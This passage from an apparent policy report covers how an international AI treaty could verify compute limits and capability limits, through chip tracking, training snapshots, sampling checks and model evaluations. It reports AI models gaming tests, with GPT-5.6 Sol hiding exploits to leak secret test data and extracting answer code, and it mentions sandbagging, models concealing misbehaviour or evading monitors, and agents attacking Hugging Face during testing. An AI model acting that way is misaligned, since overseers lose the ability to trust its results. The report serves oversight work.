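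Chip incentives might not win over China either. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was building its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" and, if so, an offer of better chips would be valuable for now. But each new restriction gives China another reason not to depend on such an offer. Market access also has limits as an incentive, because Chinese companies have already released open models, which no club can recall and which businesses across Asia, Africa and Latin America use.

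A club can act faster than the United Nations and can impose real penalties, but it may divide the world into two systems. The Indian Express article warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and prompt China to form a bloc with its own standards. Fu Cong's complaint about a "petty us-versus-them clique" suggests how Beijing would describe such a club.

The third approach is to begin with the two countries without which any agreement would fail. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the world eventually joined. MIRI's proposed executive council takes the same approach. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could press almost any other government to accept them, and they would have strong reasons to watch each other closely.

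Countries outside a bilateral agreement would have much less influence over its terms. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unequal, and later tested nuclear weapons. Each of the two parties would also have a veto, since neither could outvote the other. The agreement would last only as long as both governments wanted it, and in late 2026 one of them opposed limits on principle.

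Middle powers could instead write rules now that the United States and China might join later, as the Indian Express article recommends. They could agree on what counts as an incident, train evaluators and find out which tests work. Scher and colleagues likewise want governments to have measures ready in case leaders suddenly decide to act. But the United States and China might want to reopen a text they had no part in writing.

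Majority voting, clubs and bilateral talks can run at the same time. For now, the Nordic signatories could start an incident registry and ban the sale of untested models in their countries, while leaving limits on training to Washington and Beijing. Both measures are worth having, but a sales ban would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during the company's own testing.

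## Verifying how much computing power is used

Most plans for enforcing a limit on training rely on counting chips, which are physical objects that need buildings and electricity. The other two ingredients of a model, data and algorithms, are files that anyone can copy. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that chips are the easiest of the three to control. They expect this to hold even if developers change how they build AI. Inspectors could measure electricity use instead, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that too many other things use electricity.

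### How much hardware a training run needs

The time a training run takes equals the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. This share, called utilisation, is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which a model counts as "frontier" under California's 2025 law. Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022 that does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and reaches 40% utilisation:

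10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, which would put the site at 100 megawatts.

The calculation assumes that every chip works all month without breaking down and that the developer trains with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are several times faster and can train with shorter numbers, so in late 2026 the same run would need fewer chips and less power.

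A smaller site can do the same work if its owner is willing to wait. The table uses the same speed and utilisation.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips (100–140 MW) | 10,000 chips (10–14 MW) | 1,000 chips (1–1.4 MW) | 100 chips (0.1–0.14 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
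| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Lower compute limits are harder to verify because smaller data centres can break them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for checking or enforcing AI agreements and found a specific compute limit in four. Andrea Miotti and his co-authors would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year, so only the owner of a very large data centre could secretly break the limit. At the other extreme, MIRI's draft agreement sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in less than a year. A well-funded university department could secretly break that limit.

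### The regime in outline

The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and that developers keep records that explained the snapshots. Governments would track who owned each chip, so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about. The design had several unsolved problems, which Shavit listed for others to work on.

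Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, later divided the task into four claims. A state would have to prove that its chips did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that its declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that it has no undeclared data centres. In arms inspectors' terms, the first two claims concern correctness and the last two concern completeness. A state that wants to cheat will target the claim that inspectors check least well, so the weakest check largely determines how effective the regime is.

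### Following chips from the factory

Accounting for chips begins at the plants that make them. Fewer than 20 plants produce the most advanced chips, according to MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Other production steps are even more concentrated. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Inspectors at these plants would record each chip's identity and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Owners would have to report every later sale or move.

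Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient today, because the members of an agreement could halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. They do not consider legal and political obstacles, which would be very large for halting a plant in Taiwan or South Korea.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the untraced chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites like the one in the example.

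Inspectors also can't tell where a chip is from its owner's name. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites and using only public information.

When an agreement took effect, each state would declare its data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras pointed at the chips and joint monitoring of everything that went in or out of the gates, as has been done at missile factories under some nuclear treaties. They also want states to move their chips into a few large sites, so that inspectors would have fewer places to watch. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

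### Looking for undeclared sites

Cooling equipment often makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

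In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, largely from this test, that the smallest data centres satellites can detect hold about 10,000 H100s, and they admit that it is a single study. Four missed sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public sources can.

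Electricity records could narrow the search because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally flat demand. If utilities or their governments handed over the records, inspectors would have a list of places to visit. The list would be useless for finding a cluster of 100 chips, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use that much power.

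The number of people involved makes a large AI project harder to hide. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4 on OpenAI's list and 1,254 to Gemini on Google DeepMind's. Neither list is likely to include the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people might talk to an inspector, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. But a government that planned to cheat would use a small group of loyal staff and watch them closely, and automation will probably reduce the number of people it needs.

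If inspectors did control the supply of new chips, they would have to make this search thoroughly only once, at the start, when they would know least. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state deliberately hid its sites, nobody could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. According to the table, 10,000 could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Soon after an agreement began, inspectors could be fairly confident that a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was being kept, but for a limit of 10²⁴ they would have to rely on chip records and informants.

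### Checking the work at a declared site

The simplest record of what a data centre did is its operator's own log. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how cloud companies could report each customer's compute to the US Commerce Department twice a year. The company would multiply the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were in use, which is a rearrangement of the formula for training time. Auditors would compare the result with billing records.

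An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can check whether the declared jobs add up to the site's total, but this check is vulnerable to misreported utilisation. If the operator in the example reports 40% utilisation but reaches 44%, the unreported four percentage points come to 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, ten times MIRI's limit. Adding up compute can expose a large hidden job, but a small one at a big site falls within the margin of error.

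Shavit's snapshots address this by recording what the chips were computing. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and calculate a hash of it, a short string that would change if the copy changed and that nobody could use to reconstruct the copy. Inspectors would get the hashes, and the developer would keep the copies, the training data, the settings and the checkpoints (complete versions of the model saved at intervals).

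Inspectors could later choose a stretch of training between two checkpoints. A computer that both sides trusted would repeat that stretch from the earlier checkpoint, using the declared data and settings, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If they matched, the developer had probably described the stretch truthfully. The weights saved at each checkpoint are good evidence because they depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, and there are so many of them that a different run would almost certainly not produce the same values.

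Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could fake such records, but he did not prove it. Even an honest rerun of the training gives slightly different numbers because the hardware's arithmetic varies slightly, so inspectors have to accept near matches, which a cheat might try to exploit. Baker and colleagues still list tests for specially designed fake data and code among the open research problems. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew no reliable way to tell it from training. Until someone found one, he would have exempted some chips, so his guarantee covered only the chips a state agreed to have monitored.

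### How many checks are enough

Repeating all of a data centre's work would take as many chips as the original, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the work breaks the rule and they make *n* checks, the chance that they find at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the work breaks the rule, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% does, it takes about 3,200 checks to reach 96%. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of work that breaks the rule, not on the total amount of work, so a giant data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

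The formula assumes that the operator committed to its records before it knew which ones inspectors would choose, that the records are complete, and that a check always detects a breach. If checks detected only half the breaches they covered, inspectors would need about 600 checks. If one check in 100 wrongly flagged honest work, each round of 300 checks would produce about three false accusations, which few governments would tolerate for long.

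At a large site, 1% is also a lot of computing. In the example, it comes to 10²⁴ FLOP a month, enough to reach MIRI's limit.

Shavit used similar arithmetic to work out how many chips inspectors would have to examine in person. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and someone secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. This would take about 3,800 H100s running at full speed, or roughly one chip in 2,600. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips involved will hold at least one snapshot from that month. To have a 90% chance of finding one of these chips, inspectors would have to examine about 6,300 chips a month, or 77,000 a year.

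Faster chips make the search harder, because a training run needs fewer of them. With chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit's estimate of the number to check rises to 232,000 a year. He assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021. Epoch's count of chips is already twice the ten million he assumed, which would double the number of inspectors needed.

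That is still manageable, but the number of checks rises steeply for smaller runs. To catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would need about 2.4 million checks a year even with H100s. Shavit's figures also apply only to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time.

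### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign an account of their own work | The fullest view of the computation | Determined states could probably defeat today's chips |
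| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Imprecise, and unfinished as a method |
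| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Simple and almost ready | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | May work without the other state's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

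If each of the six layers missed half of all breaches and the layers failed independently, fewer than 2% of breaches would escape all six. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on staff talking. A state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken all three. The technical layers also share a weakness, because each needs equipment that both governments trust, and one of those governments may have built it.

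Chips that recorded their own activity would give inspectors the most information. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, which could include the logging that Shavit wanted. But engineers designed these features to stop ordinary hackers, not a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Software updates usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

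Separate devices avoid some of this, because their makers can keep them simple and put security ahead of speed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passed through. The operator would store the data, and the inspectors would store the hashes. Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them, and a separate secure facility would check that data against the declared work.

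The design is meant to work even if the operator and the inspectors distrust each other. Glass splitters divide the light in the cable, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive, and neither side has to rely on a processor the other built. The device would also remove small variations in the traffic's format and timing that could carry hidden messages.

The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building over the network, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk or laid another cable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They have published only a specification, so there is no real device to test against the attacks a hostile government would try.

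### How soon it could work

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each part would take to prepare. States could set up a chip registry, inspect declared data centres and search satellite images within a year. Joint monitoring of the gates could take up to two years. Chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world were two to four years away. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each existing chip would take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and install. AI chips with strong enough security built in might take three to five years.

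Scher and Thiergart concluded that most verification methods were not ready, but verification was probably feasible even at short notice because governments could let inspectors in where the technology was missing. Harack and colleagues were more cautious about rules on what data centres compute, which they classed as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check the work without exposing secrets.

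The two reports differ mainly in what they assume about governments. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover it. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can spread training over many small sites. With the United States opposed to international limits, governments in late 2026 look much more like the ones Harack and colleagues describe, so five years is the safer figure for planning.

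These reports agree that chip-based verification can probably work, but their conclusions aren't independent. Aaron Scher is an author of both, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and on Baker's. So far, the evidence is mostly analysis by people who know each other's arguments well.

There is also little sign that the five years have begun. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and privacy-preserving verification among the tools that did not yet exist "at governance grade". Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for the kind of secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each. They expected another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware-based methods more broadly.

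If governments needed a technical check much sooner, Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Chips that only answer questions send out text, at a few kilobytes a page. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

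This needs ordinary networking equipment, cameras and inspections, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it would hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat it.

A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check, because a chip without power cannot train anything. Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies, since it would also cut off every hospital, company and government office that relied on the same chips.

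### Why a fixed limit weakens

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years.

On H100s, a month's training would then need about 3,700 chips and five megawatts, down from 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts. Clymer's program would probably miss a site that small. Faster chips would shrink the site further.

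Epoch's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the requirement after three years would be between about 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the slowest rate would cut the requirement by more than four fifths. The calculation also assumes that past progress continues and that a cheat knows the best methods, which companies increasingly keep secret.

Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep up, but then they would have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. Baker and colleagues do not think any fixed limit can work indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and have time to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

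Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together complete a run too large for any one of them. A search for very large buildings would miss these sites, but a registry that followed each chip might still work, which is their main reason for wanting to track chips instead of data centres. However, the registry would cover only specialised AI chips. If developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary gaming hardware, no regime of this kind could contain those models without monitoring people's home computers, which Shavit ruled out as unacceptable.

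Developers use more and more compute after the main training run, both for further training and for letting a finished model work longer on each problem. A limit that counts only the main run would miss this. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers any use of thousands of chips for several months, including running models for customers, but to check that use, inspectors would need access to samples of an enormous number of stored conversations. The scheme would not cover smaller uses, and running a stolen copy of a dangerous model may take only a few chips.

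Compute records also cannot show whether a permitted job is going wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on models that OpenAI had already trained, and an accurate log would have recorded the job as a safety test.

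## Verifying what an AI model can do

Governments may count chips because chips are easy to count, but their main concern is what the finished model can do. A treaty could try to limit that directly, for instance by forbidding any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Such a limit would not need lowering every time algorithms improved, and it would allow large but harmless models. Some plans already depend on a capability limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level", which only works if someone can tell which models are above it.

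To certify that a model is below a capability limit, an inspector has to establish four things:

1. The model tested is the model in use.
2. The test measures the dangerous ability.
3. The elicitation was strong enough, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools and extra training brought out the model's full ability.
4. The result still holds after someone gives the model new tools or trains it further.

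The certificate is worthless if any of the four is false. An inspector who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, is only 66% sure that all four are true.

### What each check involves

Testers usually reach a model over the internet, so they cannot see which weights produced its answers. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June, using the finished model and a "railfree" version that OpenAI provided. Nothing suggests that OpenAI switched models, but an inspector from a rival state would want proof that it had not. The inspector would also have to ask about models used inside the company, because a treaty limited to products would not have covered the unreleased model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

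Choosing the right test is difficult because the most realistic tests are often too dangerous to run. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid or help a volunteer grow a real pathogen. They use substitutes, such as a simulated network or a written virology exam, and must then judge how well the results predict what the model could do in practice. A model might pass the virology exam, for example, but be no help to someone working in a laboratory.

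Elicitation can greatly change a model's result without any change to its weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games played without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two settings being off. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condenses long conversations so they fit in its memory. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

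OpenAI looked for those settings because it wanted a higher score. Under a treaty that limited capability, it would gain by leaving them off. Developers are normally best placed to elicit a model's abilities because they know it best, but such a treaty would give them a reason to do it badly.

Giving a model new tools can also make an earlier test result obsolete. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, let OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then wrote others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A certificate issued for a model without the ability to run code would not cover the same model after it gained that ability.

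Testing every update from scratch would take a lot of work, so testers sometimes extend an earlier verdict. After reviewing GPT-5, METR judged that further small steps from that model were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. It then accepted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as such a step because it found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or access to tools that mattered for those risks. This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on knowing what the developer changed.

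### Why a failed test proves little

If a model breaks into a test network without help, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon.

Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 1% of attempts. Testers who try it 50 times have a 61% chance of seeing no successes, and may well report that the model cannot do it. With 300 attempts, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But a criminal who runs the model 1,000 times can expect about ten successes, and OpenAI's July test alone involved about 1,200 agents.

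Even 300 failures are evidence only about the prompts and tools the testers tried. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their ability. A rule that takes effect when a model succeeds, such as a duty to stop training, therefore rests on much better evidence than a certificate that a model is harmless.

Testers can still argue indirectly that a model lacks an ability. If a model cannot do the easy steps of an attack, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably cannot do the whole attack. METR also argued indirectly when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had proved unreliable, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable, but a rival government might not accept a conclusion based partly on the company's own scores.

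### A 24-hour limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to the model. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A treaty could, for example, ban models with a time horizon above 24 hours.

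GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure for its time horizon, and calculated it in three ways. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

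| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Broken |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so one test of one model could show that its developer had kept the limit or broken it by a wide margin, depending on how cheating is treated. Even governments that agreed on how to treat cheating could dispute the result, because the 24-hour limit falls inside the confidence interval under METR's standard method. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time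 work.

METR's test suite also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the suite would have almost no tasks near a 24-hour limit. METR does not consider any of its three figures robust.

How to score cheating depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. If the aim is to limit the ability to write complex software, copying the answer should not count as success, because it does not show that the model could have written the program. But counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. If the aim is to limit cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a hidden flaw in the test environment is itself evidence of the dangerous ability. METR's standard method would record this behaviour as a failure, even though it is what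 inspectors would most want to know about.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it describes the state of the game to the model, passes on the model's moves and determines how much the model can remember.

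With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long conversations. These features had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. A treaty that capped scores at 80% would have allowed GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness and banned it with the Provider Adapter harness.

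An inspector could not assume that the most expensive run had brought out the most ability. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. More reasoning did not always raise the score either. In the Standard harness, the model scored 17.5% with a low reasoning setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% with reasoning off, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

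ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models fairly, since it gives every company's model the same simple interface. It keeps the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. A treaty would need results closer to the second kind, because users and attackers get those features too. But ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it depends more on the company whose model it is testing.

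Many news reports soon made the mistake of comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did so too. A government accused of breaking a limit would have more reason than a journalist to choose the figure that suited it. Even a correct comparison does not establish how the score relates to danger. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general human-level ability.

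### What the available designs would check

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to make a capability limit workable. Most would help with only some of the four checks.

| Design | Is it the same model? | Is it the right test? | Was elicitation strong enough? | Does the result still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests with pre-set scoring | No help | Yes, until the tests go out of date | Sets a minimum effort | Makes repeat tests comparable |
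| Joint testing by several states | Only with access to the weights | Several teams must agree | Strong if rivals take part | Only if access continues |
| Embedded evaluators | Strong | Internal incidents add to the evidence | Strong, using the developer's own methods | Strong while access lasts |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Strong | No help | No help | Reveals a change in weights, but not its effect |
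| Safety margin | No help | No help | Allows for some missed ability | Allows for some progress |
| Compute trigger | Identifies runs to test | No help | No help | Can trigger a new test after large further training |
| Perplexity limit | Weak, since it measures an early stage of the model | General ability only | No prompting needed | Misses later training and new tools |
| Audited process rules | Records can link test and product | Depends on the test required | Can require a minimum effort | Can require new tests |

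### Agreed tests and rival testers

Governments could agree on how to score a model before anyone tested it. A treaty annex would specify the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the budget and how to treat cheating. Under such rules, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had one time horizon instead of three. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November have promised a common evaluation framework. OpenAI says it will push for "compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities" and to deciding when development should slow or stop.

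Tests go out of date quickly. On the same Standard harness, OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra within a few months. If a treaty named its tests in the main text, the parties would have to ratify each new version, so they would need to let a technical committee replace the tests instead.

A developer could also train its model to fail published tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Secret tasks avoid this, but one government has to trust that the other did not write them to catch a particular company. Each side could write half of the tasks and give the other a hash of the file in advance. Nobody could then change the tasks after seeing the model, and both sides could read them once the test was over.

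Joint testing by several governments' institutes would address the developer's incentive to do a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, because an institute from a rival state would want to find any dangerous ability. Different teams would also make different mistakes. If three teams worked independently and each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden ability, all three would miss it only one time in eight. They would all miss it more often if they shared the same prompts and tools, because they would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

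The British and American institutes set a modest precedent in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits for development above a compute threshold. The audits would cover the model and the developer's information security and management practices, and an international network of institutes could pause work if the risks were unacceptable. No institute has anything like that authority now, and the British one depends on developers' goodwill even for access to models.

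If a limit applied to the United States and China, the most important testers would be American and Chinese. Each side would learn how to bring out the most dangerous abilities of the other's models, which would help an attacker. An inspector might also steal the weights.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Embedding evaluators was the first step in Dario Amodei's September plan, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it. By November, OpenAI had evaluators that Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

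This design does well on all four checks. An embedded evaluator could see which model a developer's customers and staff were using, try the developer's best harness, read reports of internal incidents and learn about a new training run before it finished. A tester who has only a few weeks of online access to a finished model can do none of this.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed such incidents and shared them. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether training had improved the model's conduct or taught it to avoid the monitors. To find out, METR would need "deep access to internal systems", which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

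The terms of access matter as much as its depth. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

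An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nuclear regulation offers a partial remedy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at commercial reactors, where they have a legal right to be, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators could have a similar legal right of access and a similar limit on how long they work with one company.

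It is hard to imagine the United States giving a Chinese official an employee's access to OpenAI, or China giving an American official the same access to Moonshot AI. Embedded evaluators would more likely report to their own government, which would pass a summary to the other. Because the other government would have to trust that summary, embedding evaluators would work much better for national regulation than for a treaty between the two countries.

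### Proof of which model was tested

Confirming that the tested model is the one in use requires the most technical methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research lists certifying model evaluations as one of three goals, along with tracking chips and showing that the chips are not being used for large-scale training.

In one version, the developer would give the inspectors a hash of the model's weights. Both sides would then load the weights onto a computer they trusted, confirm that the hash matched and run the tests there. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would suit this.

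Inspectors would still have to confirm that the service customers use runs the weights they tested. They could pick past answers at random and run the same questions again on the tested weights. The developer would need to have stored the random choices used to generate each answer, because otherwise the same model could answer differently the second time. A few hundred random checks would probably expose a service that secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers. Alternatively, a secure chip could sign each answer together with the hash of the weights that produced it. Inspectors would then not have to rerun questions, but governments would first have to trust the chip.

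Comparing hashes can establish that two sets of weights are identical, but not what the model can do. The same release of GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so a certificate would have to cover the harness, the tools and the settings as well as the weights. A hash also changes completely when a developer alters a single number in the weights. A company that updated its model every week would therefore need 52 certificates a year, and the hashes would not show which updates mattered. Sampling customers' answers would miss any model that a company ran only for its own staff.

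### Margins and compute triggers

A treaty could require action well below the level of capability that governments consider dangerous, much as engineers who cannot measure a load exactly build a bridge to carry more than they expect. For example, if better settings can triple a model's score on a test, a tester might set the limit at a third of the score considered dangerous.

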